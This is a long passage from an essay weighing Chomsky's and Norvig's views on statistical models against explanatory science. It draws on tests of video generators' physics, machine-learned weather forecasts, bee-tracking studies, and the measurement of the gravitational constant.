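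The last row of the table is more awkward for Chomsky, who used this task as an example of statistics and linguistic structure working well together. Gambell and Yang's best learner used no statistics. It applied the stress rule, stored the words it found, and used them to break up later utterances. Children seem to do something similar, since a child who says "I was have" has apparently split "behave" into "be" and "have". Gambell and Yang concluded that infants may not use transitional probabilities to find words at all.

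The study also does not show that statistics must fail without the stress rule. Gambell and Yang say that their result covers only one method, and they report that a 1999 model by Michael Brent reached 70 to 80 per cent on both measures. Brent's program has no information about stress and looks for the vocabulary that describes a whole body of speech most compactly. Gambell and Yang reject it as a theory of how infants learn because it needs too much computation. That is a fair objection, but it does not make the program's output less accurate. Gambell and Yang took their own stress marks from a dictionary, and they acknowledge that somebody still has to measure how much stress information real speech provides. Perruchet's *Beyond transitional probability computations* describes transitional probabilities as the prevalent account of this kind of learning, which helps explain why people read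 a result against them as a result against statistics in general.

Brent's model also raises a problem for Chomsky's claim that he knew of no success without properties of language built in. The program assumes that speech consists of words from a reusable vocabulary. If that assumption counts as a property of language, almost every model of language has one built in, and the claim excludes almost nothing. Otherwise, Brent's program is a counterexample. The premise that statistical work on language is not concerned with structure is similarly unclear. It fits chains of word probabilities well enough, but Norvig points out that many trained models assign probabilities to trees and to categories of words, and Chomsky's complaint does not obviously apply to those.

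### Galileo, galaxies and bees

Chomsky cites Galileo for the claim that principles appear only under idealisation. At Mainz, Chomsky (2010) said in *Poverty of Stimulus* that treating linguistics as the analysis of a corpus is like renaming physics "meter reading science". Physicists read meters to find out something else. He added that Galileo's patrons might well have asked why anyone should study a ball on a frictionless plane, which does not exist, instead of real flowers growing and leaves fluttering.

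Chomsky then told the story of Galileo and the falling balls. He doubts that Galileo ever dropped anything from the tower of Pisa, and thinks the test would probably have failed because too much else affects a real fall. In Chomsky's account, Galileo instead reasoned that two balls of the same size and mass must fall at the same rate. Moving them closer together changes nothing, and letting them touch should change nothing either, even though they then form one object of twice the mass. Mass therefore does not affect the rate of fall.

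Galileo's elegant reasoning can't establish by itself that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass. Two identical charged balls in an electric field also accelerate equally, whether apart or joined, yet a heavier ball with the same charge accelerates more slowly. Joining the two balls doubles the charge along with the mass, which hides the effect of mass. Gravity differs because its pull on an object is always proportional to the object's mass, and only measurement could show that. Idealisation gave Galileo the right idea, but other people's experiments on real objects were needed to confirm it.

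Norvig agrees that physicists idealise, but he objects that a physicist who ignores friction in one problem still regards it as part of physics, whereas Chomsky wrote in 1965 that the observed use of language cannot be the subject matter of a serious linguistics. Chomsky took a milder view in his interview with Katz, where he held that one finds the fundamental principles first and adds the "thousand other variables" later if one wants a better approximation. On this milder view, he and Norvig disagree mainly about the order of work and whether a theorist may leave the other variables to someone else.

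Experiment is a harder requirement to defend, because it isn't possible in some sciences. Liberman's example is a 1981 survey of 2,400 galaxies by the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, which gave an early hint that galaxies lie along vast filaments with empty regions between them. Astronomers can't experiment on galaxies. One commenter on his post mentioned Kepler, who derived his laws from Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Another, Chris Brew, pointed to the physician John Snow, who traced a cholera outbreak to the pump in Broad Street by interviewing Londoners and mapping cases.

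These cases show that scientists can find principles in records of uncontrolled events. But planets are easier to study this way than most things, because they move through almost empty space and the sun's pull on them far outweighs every other. Much of the separation of causes that Galileo had to do in his head was therefore already done. Snow's evidence was messier, and he made progress with it because he already suspected the water. Someone with a corpus doesn't automatically have either advantage. It seems reasonable to replace Chomsky's demand for experiments with a weaker one, that a scientist needs some way to tell the causes apart.

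Liberman concentrated on bees. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize in 1973 for his work on how bees communicate, warned in the preface to a popular book against studying simple natural phenomena with overly elaborate apparatus. He had taken up bees because a distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory experiments that they were colour-blind, which anyone who had watched bees among flowers had reason to doubt. Von Frisch's student Martin Lindauer plotted flights over open country and recorded how one bee spent each of the 25 days of its life. Liberman thought the weakness of bee science in those years was that it had too few observations to choose between theories. As late as 2005, J. R. Riley and colleagues could track only 17 bees when they used radar to check whether bees really fly where a dancing bee directs them, because each had to carry a small transponder. Liberman strongly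 suspected that bee scientists would be delighted to have tracks of millions.

Field observation started von Frisch's work and corrected a laboratory error, which is a good answer to Chomsky's description of bee science as a series of "highly contrived, very intricate experiments". It is a weaker answer to his complaint about unanalysed data. Von Frisch settled the question of colour with an experiment, training bees to feed at a coloured card and then testing whether they could find it among grey ones. Riley's team recorded flights to test a particular claim about the dance. Liberman himself says that bee scientists compiled observations to learn how bees navigate and divide up work, not for their own sake. Nobody in his account measures success by how closely a model reproduces the recorded flights.

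Liberman added, in reply to a comment, that Chomsky's examples are chosen to look both too complicated to analyse and too trivial to be worth analysing. Listeners who accept this about leaves outside a window may assume it about recorded speech without noticing. The motions of galaxies are also complicated, but nobody considers them trivial.

### Norvig's count of journals and prizes

Chomsky also claimed that this notion of success is new. His argument does not depend on it, since an old standard can also be a bad one, but Norvig tested the claim. He took Chomsky to mean that scientists have always aimed at "providing insight" and that aiming at "accurately modeling the world" is new.

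Norvig picked an article at random from the current issue of *Science*. It described a new transparent electrode, made by adding chlorine to the surface of indium tin oxide, which raised the efficiency of a green light-emitting diode to 54 per cent. He judged it much more about accurate modelling than about insight. He then read all the titles and abstracts in that issue and in the current issue of *Cell*, and looked at the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science. He concluded that every one was more about accurate modelling, although all had some theoretical insight too. He admitted that the task was ill-defined and that he might be biased. He had considered hiring online workers to judge instead, but people who knew the service told him the questions were too hard for the workers.

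Norvig's caveats are right, but his method has worse problems. He gave no rule for classifying papers, and he was the only judge of a question on which he had already taken sides. Everything he sorted fell into one class, so the test gives no sign that anything could have fallen into the other. In 2010 the physics prize went to experiments on graphene, the chemistry prize to a way of joining carbon atoms using palladium, and the medicine prize to in vitro fertilisation. It is a stretch to call in vitro fertilisation an accurate model of the world. A third class for useful techniques would have included the chemistry and medicine prizes, as well as the electrode.

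More seriously, the survey tests a different claim from Chomsky's. He said that approximating *unanalysed* data was new. The electrode researchers deliberately changed a material and measured the effect, which is a controlled experiment of the sort he recommends. A paper that reports precise measurements and offers little theory need not resemble a statistical analysis of a film of leaves. And a sample from 2010 and 2011 could show at most what scientists were doing then, whereas Chomsky's claim was about the whole history of science.

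Norvig needed only one old example to refute a claim of complete novelty. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles they found in long runs of records, with no account of why eclipses happen. By 2012 Chomsky had conceded that there had been "things like it in the past", which left only a claim about how common the practice had become.

The survey does support Norvig's more general point that describing the world accurately takes up most of a scientist's time. He quotes the physicist Robert Millikan, who said in his Nobel lecture that science walks on two feet, theory and experiment. Chomsky could agree, since he said that anyone who enjoys collecting butterflies is welcome to, so long as they do not confuse it with a search for explanatory principles. The premise that science looks for principles therefore holds if it means that the search is one thing scientists do and that facts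 get much of their value from it, but not if it excludes gathering facts from science. Liberman adds that prediction can be useful in itself, as with climate change, asteroid strikes or inflation, and that it is also a way to test whether a theory is correct.

### Data and phenomena

More than twenty years before this dispute began, the philosophers Bogen and Woodward (1988) drew a distinction in *Saving the Phenomena* that clarifies much of it. Scientists observe *data*, such as photographs of particle tracks or response times in a psychology experiment. Data serve as evidence for *phenomena*, such as the decay of a particle or the tendency to remember the last items on a list best. Bogen and Woodward argued that scientific theories generally explain the phenomena, not the data.

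Their main example is the statement that lead melts at 327 °C, which nobody observes. An experimenter might put powdered lead in a thin glass tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, heat it, and take a reading when the tube changes colour. Repeated readings will differ a little because each depends on the purity of the lead, the gap between the metal and the sensor, how quickly the experimenter notices the change, and other things that nobody can list completely. A theory of how lead atoms bind together may explain why lead melts at about 327 °C, but it cannot explain why a particular reading was 327.6.

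The experimenter estimates the melting point by averaging the readings. This works if the small disturbances are independent, similar in size, and as likely to push a reading up as down, and if their effects add up. The readings then cluster symmetrically around the true value, so their mean is a good estimate of it. The experimenter also reports a margin of error, as in 327.5 ± 0.1.

The distinction between data and phenomena gives Chomsky a principled reason for not trying to account for every sentence in a corpus, which can otherwise sound like an excuse. A corpus is data, while the fact that "can" goes with "swim" in the question about eagles is a phenomenon. A theory of grammar has to explain that fact, not each sentence printed in the *Wall Street Journal*. Bogen and Woodward say that a discipline which tries to predict and explain what its members observe is usually at a naive and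 primitive stage. The distinction also has a precedent in Newton's *Principia*. Kirsten Walsh, writing on a University of Otago blog, used it to interpret the book, in which Newton called general propositions about how the planets and their moons move "phenomena", and did not use the word for individual sightings.

Norvig can also use the distinction between data and phenomena, because getting from one to the other takes statistics. The average of the melting point readings is a trained model in his sense, with a single parameter that the experimenter sets from data. Without that average, there would be no melting point for a theory to explain. Someone who counts words in a corpus may likewise be establishing a phenomenon. Norvig's counts of *cie* and *cei* showed that a familiar rule about English spelling was wrong, which no single page of English could have shown.

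Whether fitting a corpus can reveal a phenomenon therefore depends largely on whether the disturbances cancel out. Those that affect a thermometer cancel out as the readings accumulate, but many of those that affect speech do not. Limited memory always makes people avoid sentences like the one about the cat, the dog and the man, and never makes them produce extra ones, so a larger corpus only records more precisely how rare such sentences are. A model of that corpus gives them a very low probability, but their rarity alone does not show whether they break a rule or are merely hard to follow. Chomsky avoids this problem by constructing sentences and asking speakers about them. Speakers accept "How many cars did he wonder whether the mechanics fixed?" but reject "How many mechanics did he wonder whether fixed the cars?", although the second question makes sense. He told his Carleton audience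 that nobody would find such sentences in a corpus, and that linguists construct them as an experiment. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, he is choosing data in which the disturbances are small.

Ioannis Votsis disputes this distinction in *Making contact with observations*. He argues that no theory makes predictions by itself, but that theories do entail the data once scientists add suitable assumptions about the circumstances. His examples are the melting point of lead and the discovery of Neptune. Newtonian theory gave the wrong positions for Uranus until astronomers added an unseen planet to their assumptions, and in 1846 they pointed a telescope at the predicted place and found it.

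At Mainz, Chomsky said that when evidence contradicts an account that ought to be true, the scientist's task is to show that people have misread the evidence, and that almost all of science proceeds this way. The astronomers who predicted Neptune did much the same when they kept Newton's theory and attributed the mismatch in Uranus's orbit to something nobody had yet seen. One of them, Urbain Le Verrier, tried it again with Mercury, whose orbit also failed to fit, but the planet he proposed did not exist. The move was respectable in 1846 because anyone could check the added assumption separately. A linguist who attributes a gap between grammar and corpus to the limits of memory can meet the same standard. Psychologists can measure how many unfinished clauses a listener can keep track of, and the theory of grammar together with that measurement should then predict which sentences people avoid.

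## Tests of Chomsky's examples from video, weather and bees

When Chomsky imagined forecasting from film of leaves or bees, nobody had tried it on a large scale. Since then, engineers have trained neural networks on very large collections of video and on decades of weather records, and biologists have filmed thousands of marked bees day and night. Chomsky expected projects like these to predict very well and explain nothing. For falling objects, at least, the predictions have been less accurate than he expected.

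### Falling balls in generated video

A video generator is a neural network that engineers train on a very large collection of clips, most of which show ordinary scenes rather than experiments. They typically add random noise to each clip and adjust the network's parameters until it can restore the original. They don't program any laws of motion into it. A user supplies a first picture and a line of text, and the network produces frames that could follow. It resembles the statistician in Chomsky's example of the film of leaves, except that it generates a likely scene instead of forecasting a particular one.

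Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, tested whether six generators make objects fall as they do on Earth. An object dropped from rest falls a distance

h = ½gt²

in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. The researchers used a graphics program to draw 75 scenes, each with a sports ball at a known height between half a metre and four metres. They gave each generator the first frame and timed the fall in the clip it produced. Solving the formula for g gave averages between 1.5 and 2.3 m/s², close to the gravity of the Moon.

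Slow falls are not necessarily wrong, because the scale and playback speed of a generated clip are unknown. The ball might be larger than it looks, or the clip might be in slow motion, like some of the footage the generators learned from. If slow motion were the whole explanation, speeding up all of a generator's clips by the same factor would correct them. The researchers estimated the best factor for each generator from 30 of the scenes and applied it to the other 45. The generators' average accelerations were then between 9.4 and 13.9 m/s², but individual falls varied widely, from 1.8 to 49 m/s² for the generator Wan 5B. Describing the ball's size and height in the text prompt did not help either.

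The researchers therefore designed a test that needs no ruler or clock. If two balls start together at heights h₁ and h₂, then h₁ = ½gt₁² and h₂ = ½gt₂². Dividing one equation by the other gives

h₁/h₂ = t₁²/t₂²

Gravity and the units of length and time cancel, because any error in them affects both balls equally. A ball with four times as far to fall takes twice as long, on the Earth or the Moon, at normal speed or in slow motion. When the lower ball lands, the upper one should have fallen the same distance. The researchers generated clips of 50 such scenes and counted how many extra frames the upper ball needed to cover that distance. A negative number means it fell too fast.

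| Generator | Average gravity with one ball (m/s²) | Average lag of the upper ball (frames) | Range of lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | −2.8 | −35 to 23 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 4.0 | −36 to 30 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | −4.2 | −35 to 30 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 2.2 | −14 to 16 |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 6.7 | −42 to 28 |
| Wan 5B with extra training | 6.43 | −1.0 | −8 to 4 |
| Correct value | 9.81 | 0 | 0 |

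Veo 3's average lag is more than a quarter of a second at 24 frames a second. Two balls in the same video fell as if under different gravity, which slow motion cannot explain. Chomsky credited Galileo with working out by reasoning that balls fall at the same rate. Video generators trained on vast amounts of film did not reliably reproduce this result.

The numbers in the generators' names are billions of parameters. Two pairs of generators are too few to establish how size affects physical accuracy, although the researchers concluded that accuracy does not depend on size, and even that larger generators do worse. The larger Cosmos did worse on both measures, but the larger Wan had a smaller average lag than the smaller Wan, though in the opposite direction.

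The last generator in the table is a partly corrected version of Wan 5B. The researchers trained a small add-on, with about 80 million parameters, on 100 simulated clips of a single falling ball. Training took about six hours on two graphics processors. Average gravity rose to 65 per cent of the Earth's. The lag between two balls shrank to about one frame, although none of the 100 clips contained two balls. Clips of cubes sliding down slopes also improved, and the generator's versions of 361 real videos of falling objects improved modestly.

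The researchers suggest that the generator had already learned most of what it needed from ordinary footage but was giving it too little weight. This is plausible, since 100 clips are very few. But single falls still implied gravities from 1.2 to 16.6 m/s², so the add-on had hardly learned a law. Unlike film of leaves, the 100 clips showed one ball and no bounce, and a program had calculated every fall from the formula. The repair supports Norvig in that a trained model applied a regularity to a new situation, and Chomsky in that the useful data were idealised and came from the theory.

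Outsiders cannot inspect everything a commercial video generator learned from. Bingyi Kang and colleagues had already avoided this problem by training their own generators entirely on simulated films of moving and colliding balls. The generators' new films were almost perfect when the speeds and sizes were within the range of the training films. Outside that range the errors were large, so clean data alone had not been enough for these generators to learn the laws of motion. They appeared to imitate the most similar training film, matching it on colour before size, and on size before speed.

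### Newer generators

In *Principia* (2026), the same group (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues) extended the two-object method to eight phenomena, including bouncing, rolling, sliding and collisions. They filmed real pairs of objects and gave the first frames to six generators. A score of 1 means the two objects moved in exactly the relation the law requires. No generator averaged more than 0.42, although all scored about 0.8 on a standard test of how good a video looks. Google's Omni reached 0.85 for blocks of different mass, which should slide down equal slopes in equal time, but no generator scored above 0.08 for collisions.

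These results also qualify the earlier claim about size. Going from 5 to 14 billion parameters raised Wan's gravity score from 0.22 to 0.54, while Cosmos scored about 0.37 at both 2 and 14 billion. Something other than size must explain the difference between the two families, but the study does not identify it.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measured 1,280 clips from eight video generators on 40 tasks. The best generator, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100. Simulated clips that obeyed the laws averaged 97.5, which suggests the measurements are sound. All eight generators scored above 93 on liquid settling to the same level in connected tubes, and two scored about 98 on blocks of different mass sliding at the same rate. Scores for free fall averaged only 26.6. In the hardest task, ice with a stone frozen inside it melts in water. If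 the ice was floating, the water level should drop as it melts, because the stone sinks and then displaces only its own volume instead of its weight in water. All eight generators scored zero for the physics of this task. Level liquid is probably common in film and stones melting out of ice are probably rare, so these scores are what one would expect from networks that learn what usually happens.

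*PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) shows the clearest improvement. Its numerical score compares the measured ratio with the correct one and divides the smaller by the larger. If a ball should fall four times as far in a period but the generator makes it fall three times as far, the generator gets 0.75. In tests of motion, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3 scored 0.74 and 0.71 on relations within one object's movement. The six generators with public parameters scored between 0.35 and 0.56.

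Relations between objects remained harder. Each of the two leading generators made objects in the same scene behave too much alike in about three quarters of its clips. On a logarithmic scale, the typical clip from Seedance 2.5 kept 0.33 of the correct difference, and the typical clip from MiniMax-H3 kept 0.17. If one ball should take twice as long to fall as another, it would take about 1.26 times as long in the typical Seedance clip and 1.12 times as long in the typical MiniMax clip. A ball drifting towards or away from the camera can make a correct ratio of 4 look like 3.67, so the researchers estimated each ball's distance and corrected for it.

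Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, came closest to testing Chomsky's question of what will happen next. They filmed 62 real drops, stopped each film at the moment of release, and had six generators continue it. The object never fell in Cosmos-Predict-2.5's 48 clips, and it fell only once in MAGI-1's. It fell in 96 per cent of Runway's and Veo's clips, but it typically hovered first, for 1.7 seconds in Runway's and 0.9 seconds in Veo's. The delay may be partly due to the test, because both generators received only the last frame, which does not show that the object has just been let go. In the falls the researchers could measure, average gravity ranged from 3.4 to 8.1 m/s² across generators and varied very widely between clips.

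Chomsky expected his statistician to make better predictions than the physicists, but anyone who knows the formula for a falling object can still predict its fall better than these video generators. Air currents make falling leaves hard for physicists to predict, and a system built only to forecast leaves might do well. But his example depends on prediction being the easy part, which it has not been so far.

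Some of the failures come from how engineers build generators, so they do not show a limit on what models can learn from video. Most generators save computation by packing four to eight frames into one unit, but a bounce lasts only a few thousandths of a second. In *The Latent Clock*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small generators on simulated collisions. The generators got 30 per cent of collisions wrong with one frame per unit and 66 per cent wrong with eight. The researchers then concentrated frames around the expected moment of impact and penalised wrong rebound speeds during training, which cut failures from 28.1 to 4.8 per cent.

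*PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator with a reward for keeping objects close to their real paths. Its average error was 15, against 113 for the most comparable rival, which is also given several opening frames. But when closeness to the path was the only reward, the generator tended to produce simple straight movements and avoid collisions. The researchers fixed this by giving extra weight to the frames around an impact, which they located from sudden changes in acceleration. This is a small instance of Chomsky's complaint about scoring a model by its overall fit. Most frames contain no collision, so a model can fit most of the film while getting the most informative moments wrong. The fix used physics to decide which frames mattered, but the result was still a trained model.

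In a more direct test of control, *PhysEditWorld* (2026) reports one case in which a video generator was told to show falls at a quarter, three quarters and ten times normal gravity. It did not follow the instruction at first. After training on examples with different gravities, it showed faster falls under stronger gravity.

### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now does for the whole planet roughly what the forecaster in Chomsky's weather example did for one place. Its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a grid. Its machine-learned model, AIFS, is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast to many days. Engineers trained AIFS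 to reduce its errors on decades of past weather, and it contains no equations of motion.

AIFS entered regular service in February 2025, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* (2026). An ensemble version, which produces many forecasts for the same period to show how uncertain they are, followed that summer. In slides comparing the two ensembles, Haiden (2026) reported that AIFS typically made 10 to 20 per cent fewer large errors in winter temperature forecasts five days ahead outside the tropics, but was not always better over Europe.

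Researchers have also tested machine-learned models on extreme weather, where one might expect them to do worst. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that such models forecast heat extremes over land better than the IFS ensemble and miss far fewer record-breaking events. Earlier studies had found the opposite. Part of the disagreement is over which data to check the forecasts against, a choice that matters much more for extremes than for average weather. Versions of the models tuned on ECMWF's own recent data strongly outperformed the IFS when checked against weather stations.

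The results for cyclones are similar. Ho, Leung and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learned models were generally better than the IFS at forecasting where cyclones would form in the western North Pacific in 2024. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 cyclones and uses a score that compares the whole range of an ensemble's forecasts with what happened. The two machine-learned systems already in operational use beat the IFS ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide.

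Forecasting a cyclone's strength has been harder. According to *AIFS-TC* (2026), AIFS's wind speed forecasts for 70 storms in 2025 were off by an average of 28.9 knots. Its grid squares are about 28 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent the core of a cyclone. A simple correction to its output cut the average error to 10.8 knots, making AIFS about as accurate as Google's specialised cyclone model and the official forecasts. The correction improved the forecasts without adding to what meteorologists know about cyclones, which fits Chomsky's description of such work.

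### What the weather models learn from

AIFS learned from data that a physics model had already processed. According to ECMWF's description of the second ensemble version, the network trains first on data for 1979 to 2022 from ERA5, a record of the global atmosphere, and then for a much shorter time on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2018 to 2024.

ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather. Nobody has ever measured the temperature, wind and humidity of the whole atmosphere at once. Weather balloons and ships cover only scattered places, and satellites measure radiation, from which scientists infer temperature. To fill the gaps, ECMWF takes a short forecast from its physics model and adjusts it toward the observations from the same few hours, allowing for the likely errors in both. It then runs the model forward from the adjusted state and repeats the procedure. This produces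 a map of the whole atmosphere for every hour, including places where there were no instruments.

This record is far from unanalysed by Chomsky's definition. The equations of physics determine what a reading in one place implies about the weather in another, and they rule out many combinations of wind and pressure that would fit the readings. The translations that IBM's system learned from also contained other people's analysis. The network can still improve on the physics model because the observations repeatedly correct the record towards the actual weather.

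ECMWF is also trying to do without this step. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that goes straight from observations to forecasts. The network has already produced forecasts several days ahead, but it is still a research project. If it came to match AIFS, it would be a much better example of what Chomsky had in mind.

The physics model, the IFS, is also partly trained, in Norvig's terms. Clouds and small-scale turbulence are too small for its grid, so its designers represent them with simplified formulas and tune some of the formulas' numbers against observations.

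### Storms stronger than any in training

A physical law applies to a storm of any strength, including one that nobody has seen. Researchers can test whether a machine-learned model also works on unseen strengths by removing the strongest storms from its training data and then testing it on them. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network called FourCastNet without any cyclones of Category 3 or above. Its ordinary forecasts were as good as before, but it could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites the conclusion that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker storms, but treats the general question as open.

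Sun and colleagues also trained versions with strong cyclones removed from the training data for only one ocean basin. These had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, evidently by learning from strong storms elsewhere. This helps reconcile the result with the good scores on record heat. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary in another, so a global training set may include many similar days. The researchers who reported the heat results say they do not rule out difficulties beyond the range of the training data.

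Norvig's handshake table has the same limitation, but it gives no answer for a tenth justice, whereas a network always gives one. A forecaster who did not know what data the network was trained on might therefore mistake a weak storm in its output for a real prediction.

A network that fails outside its training range may still have learned something general within it. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, on conditions unlike its training data. When they added a steady source of heat in the tropics to an averaged, unchanging atmosphere, the winds responded as a classical theory predicts. A small area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic also behaved correctly, growing into a hurricane if it was deep enough, but not if they removed all the moisture from the air.

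Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that the same model, Pangu-Weather, did not reproduce the so-called butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow very quickly at first. The two studies suggest that the network has captured some of the physics of large weather systems but missed some of it at small scales. Finding this out required idealised experiments of the kind Chomsky recommends, run on the network instead of the atmosphere. Meteorologists could interpret the results because they already had the theory.

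### Tracking every bee

In his reply to Chomsky about bees on Language Log, Liberman quoted the biologist Jennifer Fewell, who wrote in 2003 that there was not yet enough data to show how information passes through a colony of social insects. Biologists have since collected such data by gluing a small printed code to each bee's back and filming the colony continuously. Software identifies every bee in every picture.

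In a study published in 2021, Benjamin Wild, Tim Landgraf and colleagues used such a system to follow thousands of honeybees through their lives in an observation hive. They recorded which bees came into contact and how, then reduced each bee's contacts on a given day to a single number, called its *network age*. They calculated it from the combination of contact patterns that best matched where in the hive bees spent their time, such as among the young, near the honey stores or by the exit. They then scaled it to be comparable to age in days.

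Biologists have known since the 1920s that worker bees tend to nurse the young early in life and forage outside the hive later, but individuals vary a great deal. Network age predicted a bee's tasks, including those some days ahead, better than its real age did, and it also better predicted how soon the bee would die. Two bees that hatched on the same day could have very different network ages.

Network age is therefore a new concept that came out of mass statistics, and it is more than a forecast of the next frame. Biologists can use it to measure how far a bee has progressed through its working life, but it does not explain why some bees progress faster than others. A well-known explanation dates from 1992, when Zhi-Yong Huang and Gene Robinson changed which bees a young worker could meet and found that contact with older workers held back its development into a forager. Controlling the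 contacts let them separate cause from effect. In the tracking data, a bee's contacts might change its role, or a change of role might bring it new contacts.

The tracking data are not unanalysed in Chomsky's sense either. The researchers recorded when each marked bee hatched, mapped the parts of the hive, and decided in advance which kinds of contact to count. Landgraf's group has also written software that finds waggle dances in the film and works out where each dance directs other bees. The software relies on von Frisch's experiments, which established how the angle and length of a dance correspond to direction and distance.

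A 2018 study by Tim Gernat, Gene Robinson and colleagues comes closer to testing an explanation with mass observation alone. They recorded more than 1.2 million contacts between bees in five colonies. People's phone calls and emails come in bursts separated by long gaps, and some researchers had proposed that these bursts slow the spread of news or disease. Gernat and colleagues found that bees' contacts also come in bursts, but when they simulated something spreading through the recorded contacts, it travelled faster than it did through a randomised version of the same network. Bursts therefore do not always slow spreading, which a forecast of a particular bee's next action could not have shown.

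## Norvig's argument that the law of gravitation is a trained model

Norvig's main example of a trained model that nobody objects to is Newton's law of gravitation. The law gives the force F between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ whose centres are a distance r apart:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The gravitational constant G is the same for every pair of bodies. Newton's theory does not predict its value, so physicists have to measure it.

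### The steps of the argument

The passage about gravitation in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* is only a few sentences long. Its steps are:

1. A trained model is a mathematical model that someone fits to data.
2. Physicists obtain G by statistical inference from experiments that contain random error.
3. The law of gravitation is therefore a trained model.
4. Chomsky has no objection to the law of gravitation.
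5. He therefore has no objection to trained models as such.

Norvig then guesses that Chomsky's real objection is to models with quadrillions of parameters, "not just one or two".

The fourth step is safe, since Chomsky told Katz that there was nothing wrong with statistics and praised Mendel's use of it. The guess about parameters also has some basis. Norvig quotes an old argument of Chomsky's that nobody can seriously propose that a child learns 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds, which would mean ten every second for about three years. At MIT, however, Chomsky complained about unanalysed data and did not mention the number of parameters. That complaint applies to small models too, since a model with two parameters can be fitted to a film of leaves as easily as one with a billion.

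The first step depends on a very broad definition of training. In a 2019 copy of *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig describes training as a procedure that takes a collection of possible models and some data points and selects the best model. For gravitation, the collection contains one version of the law for each value of G. But linguists also choose between grammars using data, for instance when they drop a rule because speakers reject the sentences it allows. Chomsky's own grammars therefore nearly qualify as trained models, except that linguists select them by judgement and not with an algorithm. Norvig might welcome that result, but it means that whether something is a trained model has little bearing on whether it is good science.

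Norvig also mentions that the law of gravitation is about continuous quantities, while linguists have traditionally preferred categories, so that a word either is a verb or is not. A grammar of that kind has no constant like G to measure, which may be part of why parameter fitting looks foreign to linguists.

### The ideal gas law

The law of gravitation gives exactly one force for each pair of masses and each distance, so it can't show that probabilistic models are respectable too. For that Norvig uses the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, its temperature T and the number N of its molecules:

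P = NkT / V

Here k is Boltzmann's constant. The derivation assumes that molecules fly around a cubic box with sides of length L without interacting. A molecule of mass m moving towards one wall at speed v hits it every 2L/v seconds and gives it a momentum of 2mv each time. The average force is therefore 2mv divided by 2L/v, or mv²/L. Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of N/V times the average of mv². In statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that treats heat as the motion of molecules, that average equals kT, which gives the law.

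Norvig calls the ideal gas law probabilistic, even though it gives a single pressure, because its derivation uses only an average over molecules whose individual speeds nobody knows. A litre of ordinary air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so random variation in the average is smaller than one part in a hundred billion. Norvig calls the law "incorrect" because a true model would follow every molecule, but he says that it predicts well and offers an insight that nobody would get from following the molecules one by one.

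This is a good example of probability and understanding going together. It is a weaker example of learning from data, because the derivation starts from the idealised assumption that molecules have no size and never attract each other, and Chomsky could use the example to support his own view.

The constant k also shows that whether a model counts as "trained" can depend on how units are defined. Physicists used to measure k, just as they still measure G. In 2019 a revision of the international system of units fixed k at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and this number now defines the kelvin. By Norvig's definition the gas law lost its trained parameter, although the behaviour of gases did not change. The uncertainty moved to the temperature at which ice, water and vapour exist together, which used to be 273.16 kelvin by definition and which physicists now have to measure.

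The same could happen to G, which *Measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G* (Rothleitner and Schlamminger, 2017) describes as a kind of conversion factor. In 1899 Max Planck proposed units based on the speed of light, Planck's constant and G. In suitable units of this kind, G equals 1 and disappears from the formula, but someone would then have to measure how many of the new units of mass make a kilogram. At today's precision, this would make the best mass measurements about ten thousand times worse. Some number always has to come from experiment, and which one depends on the choice of units.

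### How physicists measure G

Gravity between objects small enough for a laboratory is extremely weak. According to Rothleitner and Schlamminger, two one-kilogram spheres a metre apart attract each other with a force of 67 trillionths of a newton, roughly the weight of seven human cells. If one sphere hung from a spring and stretched it by ten centimetres, putting the other a metre below it would stretch the spring by less than a trillionth of a metre more. The daily tides change the hanging sphere's weight by more than ten thousand times as much as the other sphere does.

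In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls horizontally, so that the Earth's pull would not interfere. He hung a wooden beam from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed a much heavier ball near each small one. The attraction turned the beam until the resistance of the twisted wire balanced it. John Michell had designed and built this device, called a torsion balance, but died before he could use it.

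Let L be the length of the beam, m the mass of a small ball, M the mass of a large one, r the distance between the centres of each pair, and θ the angle of the twist. Each small ball feels a force GmM/r², and the two together turn the beam with a torque of GmML/r². The wire resists with a torque of κθ, where κ is its stiffness. Cavendish could find the stiffness by letting the beam swing freely, because a stiffer wire makes it swing faster. If the beam itself weighs almost nothing and one full swing takes a time t, then κ = 2π²mL²/t². Setting the two torques equal gives

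G = 2π²Lr²θ / (Mt²)

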